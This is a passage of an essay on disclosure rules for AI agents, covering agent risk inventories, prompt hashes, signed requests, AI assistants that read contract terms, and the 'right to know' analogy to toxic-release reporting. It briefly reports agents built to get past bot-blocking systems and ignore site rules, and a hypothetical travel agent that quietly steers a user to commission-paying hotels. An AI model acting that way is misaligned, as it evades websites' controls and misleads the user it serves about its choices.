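Test results and incident procedures would give specialists more to examine than AB 2013's summaries do. But the bill covers models, and much of what affects Ruth depends on the business that deploys the model. If the travel company built its agent on a covered model, it would have to link to the supplier's disclosures and report its own significant changes or retraining. The minimum list of disclosures doesn't include commissions, so the company could comply fully without revealing that it favours partner hotels.

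### Inventories and signatures that software can check

Intermediaries can cover more products if software does part of the reading. Many software companies already compile a bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components, which lets a customer search quickly for one with a newly discovered flaw. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a similar inventory for AI agents. It would record:

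- the agent's owner, purpose and version, and the model it runs on;
- its tools, with their permissions and side effects;
- what data it can reach, what it remembers and for how long;
- what it can do without human approval, and how to stop it in an emergency;
- which other agents it delegates to;
- which of its actions it logs.

The inventory is intended for security reviewers, engineers, governance teams and people investigating incidents. Instead of the system prompt, it can contain a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a text. Changing one word of the prompt produces a different hash. An auditor could therefore learn, without seeing any trade secrets, that the travel company had edited the prompt overnight, and then ask what had changed.

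Dutta and Moharir tested the format on 13 open-source agents. They made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of every change. In another comparison, the inventory made 100% of the relevant risk categories visible, while an ordinary software inventory made 10.5% visible. That result is almost circular, because a category counted as visible if the format had the right fields, and they had chosen the fields with those risks in mind. Neither result shows that reviewers who have the inventory make better decisions.

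A company can also mark fields as unknown. Dutta and Moharir allow this because they expect a format requiring full disclosure of prompts would fail in practice, but an inventory could then look complete while omitting the parts that matter most. Like H.R. 8094, the format has no field for who pays the company.

An agent identifier has the narrower purpose of showing a website who sent a request, usually through a digital signature. The agent's developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website's software checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way.

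The AI Agent Index surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Browser agents often ignored the file that sets out a website's rules for automated visitors, and some developers had designed theirs to get past systems that block bots.

A signature alone would not prove that Ruth had authorised a booking. The hotel would also need a credential, issued by someone it trusts, that ties the agent to her and sets limits on what the agent may do. Registration under the AI AGENT Act could help platforms decide which agents to accept.

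| Record | What it could show | Who would check it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | What the company says the agent can do | Security reviewers and their software | Whether the company's account is true |
| Hash of the system prompt | That the company changed the prompt | Auditors | What changed, and whether the agent really uses that prompt |
| Signed request | Which developer's agent sent it | Websites and platforms | Whether the user authorised it |
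| Credential from the user | That she authorised a booking up to €540 | The hotel and the payment service | Whether the agent chose well for her |

The hotel would benefit most, because it could reject impostors and trace a disputed booking. Ruth would benefit if a criminal's agent tried to pose as hers. But a website that can recognise agents can also block them, or show them higher prices than it shows people.

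### AI assistants that read the terms

AI assistants can also read documents written for people, and they do it in seconds. In 2018 Hamza Harkous and colleagues built a program that answered questions about privacy policies. For 82% of test questions, a correct answer was among its top three. By 2024 David Rodriguez and colleagues were using general-purpose language models to identify what companies did with personal data. They reported a score above 93% on a measure that combines the share of practices found with the share of findings that are correct. Current models are much stronger than the ones in either test. An assistant that missed one bad clause in ten would still protect its users better than their own reading does.

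Assistants that read the terms for customers could revive the informed-minority argument, which failed for software licences because so few people read them. Suppose the preference for partner hotels brings in a tenth of the travel company's revenue. The company would gain from dropping it only if more than 10% of customers would otherwise leave. If 15% of customers had an assistant that read the terms and sent them elsewhere, the company would do better to drop the preference for everyone, provided those customers had a better alternative.

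However, an assistant can find only what the document contains. If the terms state that "results may reflect commercial relationships", an assistant that understands them perfectly still cannot learn from them that Ruth's hotel pays a commission or that a cheaper one exists. It also could not learn much from OpenAI's summary of its training data.

Software may respond to a notice more strongly than people do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a simulated online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The models were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" tag, whereas similar labels made little difference to people choosing e-books through a chatbot. But the models also favoured products in the top row, and sellers could gain substantial market share by slightly changing a product's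 description. If people relied mainly on assistants to read contract terms, companies would have the same incentive to word their terms to get favourable ratings from the assistants.

A more basic problem is who controls the assistant. The AI Disclosures Project's *I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025) describes how Amazon's search once showed the best product at the lowest price, and now shows what merchants pay to put at the top. Users could not tell when or how this changed. An assistant that reads terms could change in the same way, starting out impartial and later becoming less critical of companies that pay its developer. If Ruth asked the travel company's own agent to review the company's terms, the conflict of interest would exist from the start.

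The AI Disclosures Project wants AI companies to report regularly on the internal measures they use to manage their systems, so that outsiders can see when priorities shift. It also suggests that companies could give sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, perhaps a program, that reveals only what each person has a right to know. The travel company could give its commission records to an independent body, whose software would show Ruth only whether a hotel pays commission. That would avoid both the vague wording and the trade-secret objection, though somebody would have to check that the records were complete.

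Ruth could also pay for an assistant herself or get one from a consumer organisation. That assistant would have less reason to favour hotels. Without reading anything about the travel agent, it could repeat her search on the same booking sites and show her the €142 hotel before she booked. It would need access to current prices and guest ratings, and opening those up may be more useful than disclosing how the travel company built its agent.

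### A right to know

Some supporters of disclosure would call it a success if it let people hold a company to account, even if it did not change what users buy. The Toxics Release Inventory's sponsors in Congress emphasised that Americans had a "right to know" about toxic pollution where they lived and worked, and the EPA still uses those words. People who live beside a refinery usually cannot escape its fumes by buying petrol elsewhere. They can complain, vote, sue or move away, and they need facts to do any of these well.

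Waxman's experience supports the argument. Before TRI, companies could dismiss an estimate of 80 million pounds, but afterwards they had to dispute their own figures. Similar records from travel agents could show legislators whether overpayments like Ruth's are rare or common, and give courts evidence beyond what any one customer could collect.

But a right to know depends on an institution continuing to supply the information. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports that communities had relied for decades on the EPA's estimates of cancer risk to hold polluters accountable, and that this year's estimates are missing. Residents cannot easily estimate the risk from raw emissions data themselves.

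The main objection to the accountability argument is that disclosure can replace real regulation. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who calls it "transparency-washing" when large technology companies publish information and so appear to have changed more than they have. Checking paperwork can also take up time that officials could spend on more harmful practices. Bui and Helgeson note that many states relied on disclosure alone to control toxic releases. If companies cut pollution partly because they feared stricter rules, a legislature that promises to stop at disclosure gives up much of its influence. Alston & Bird describe the purpose of H.R. 8094 as transparency for the public without regulation of AI.

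Disclosure can lead to regulation rather than crowd it out. TRI's first totals helped bring about the 1990 law because they measured something that Congress could see was harmful and could limit. The summaries that companies publish under AB 2013 don't measure anything like that, and neither would a list of subagents. If travel companies had to report how much more their customers paid than the best comparable hotel would have charged, legislators could debate that figure and restrict the practice behind it.
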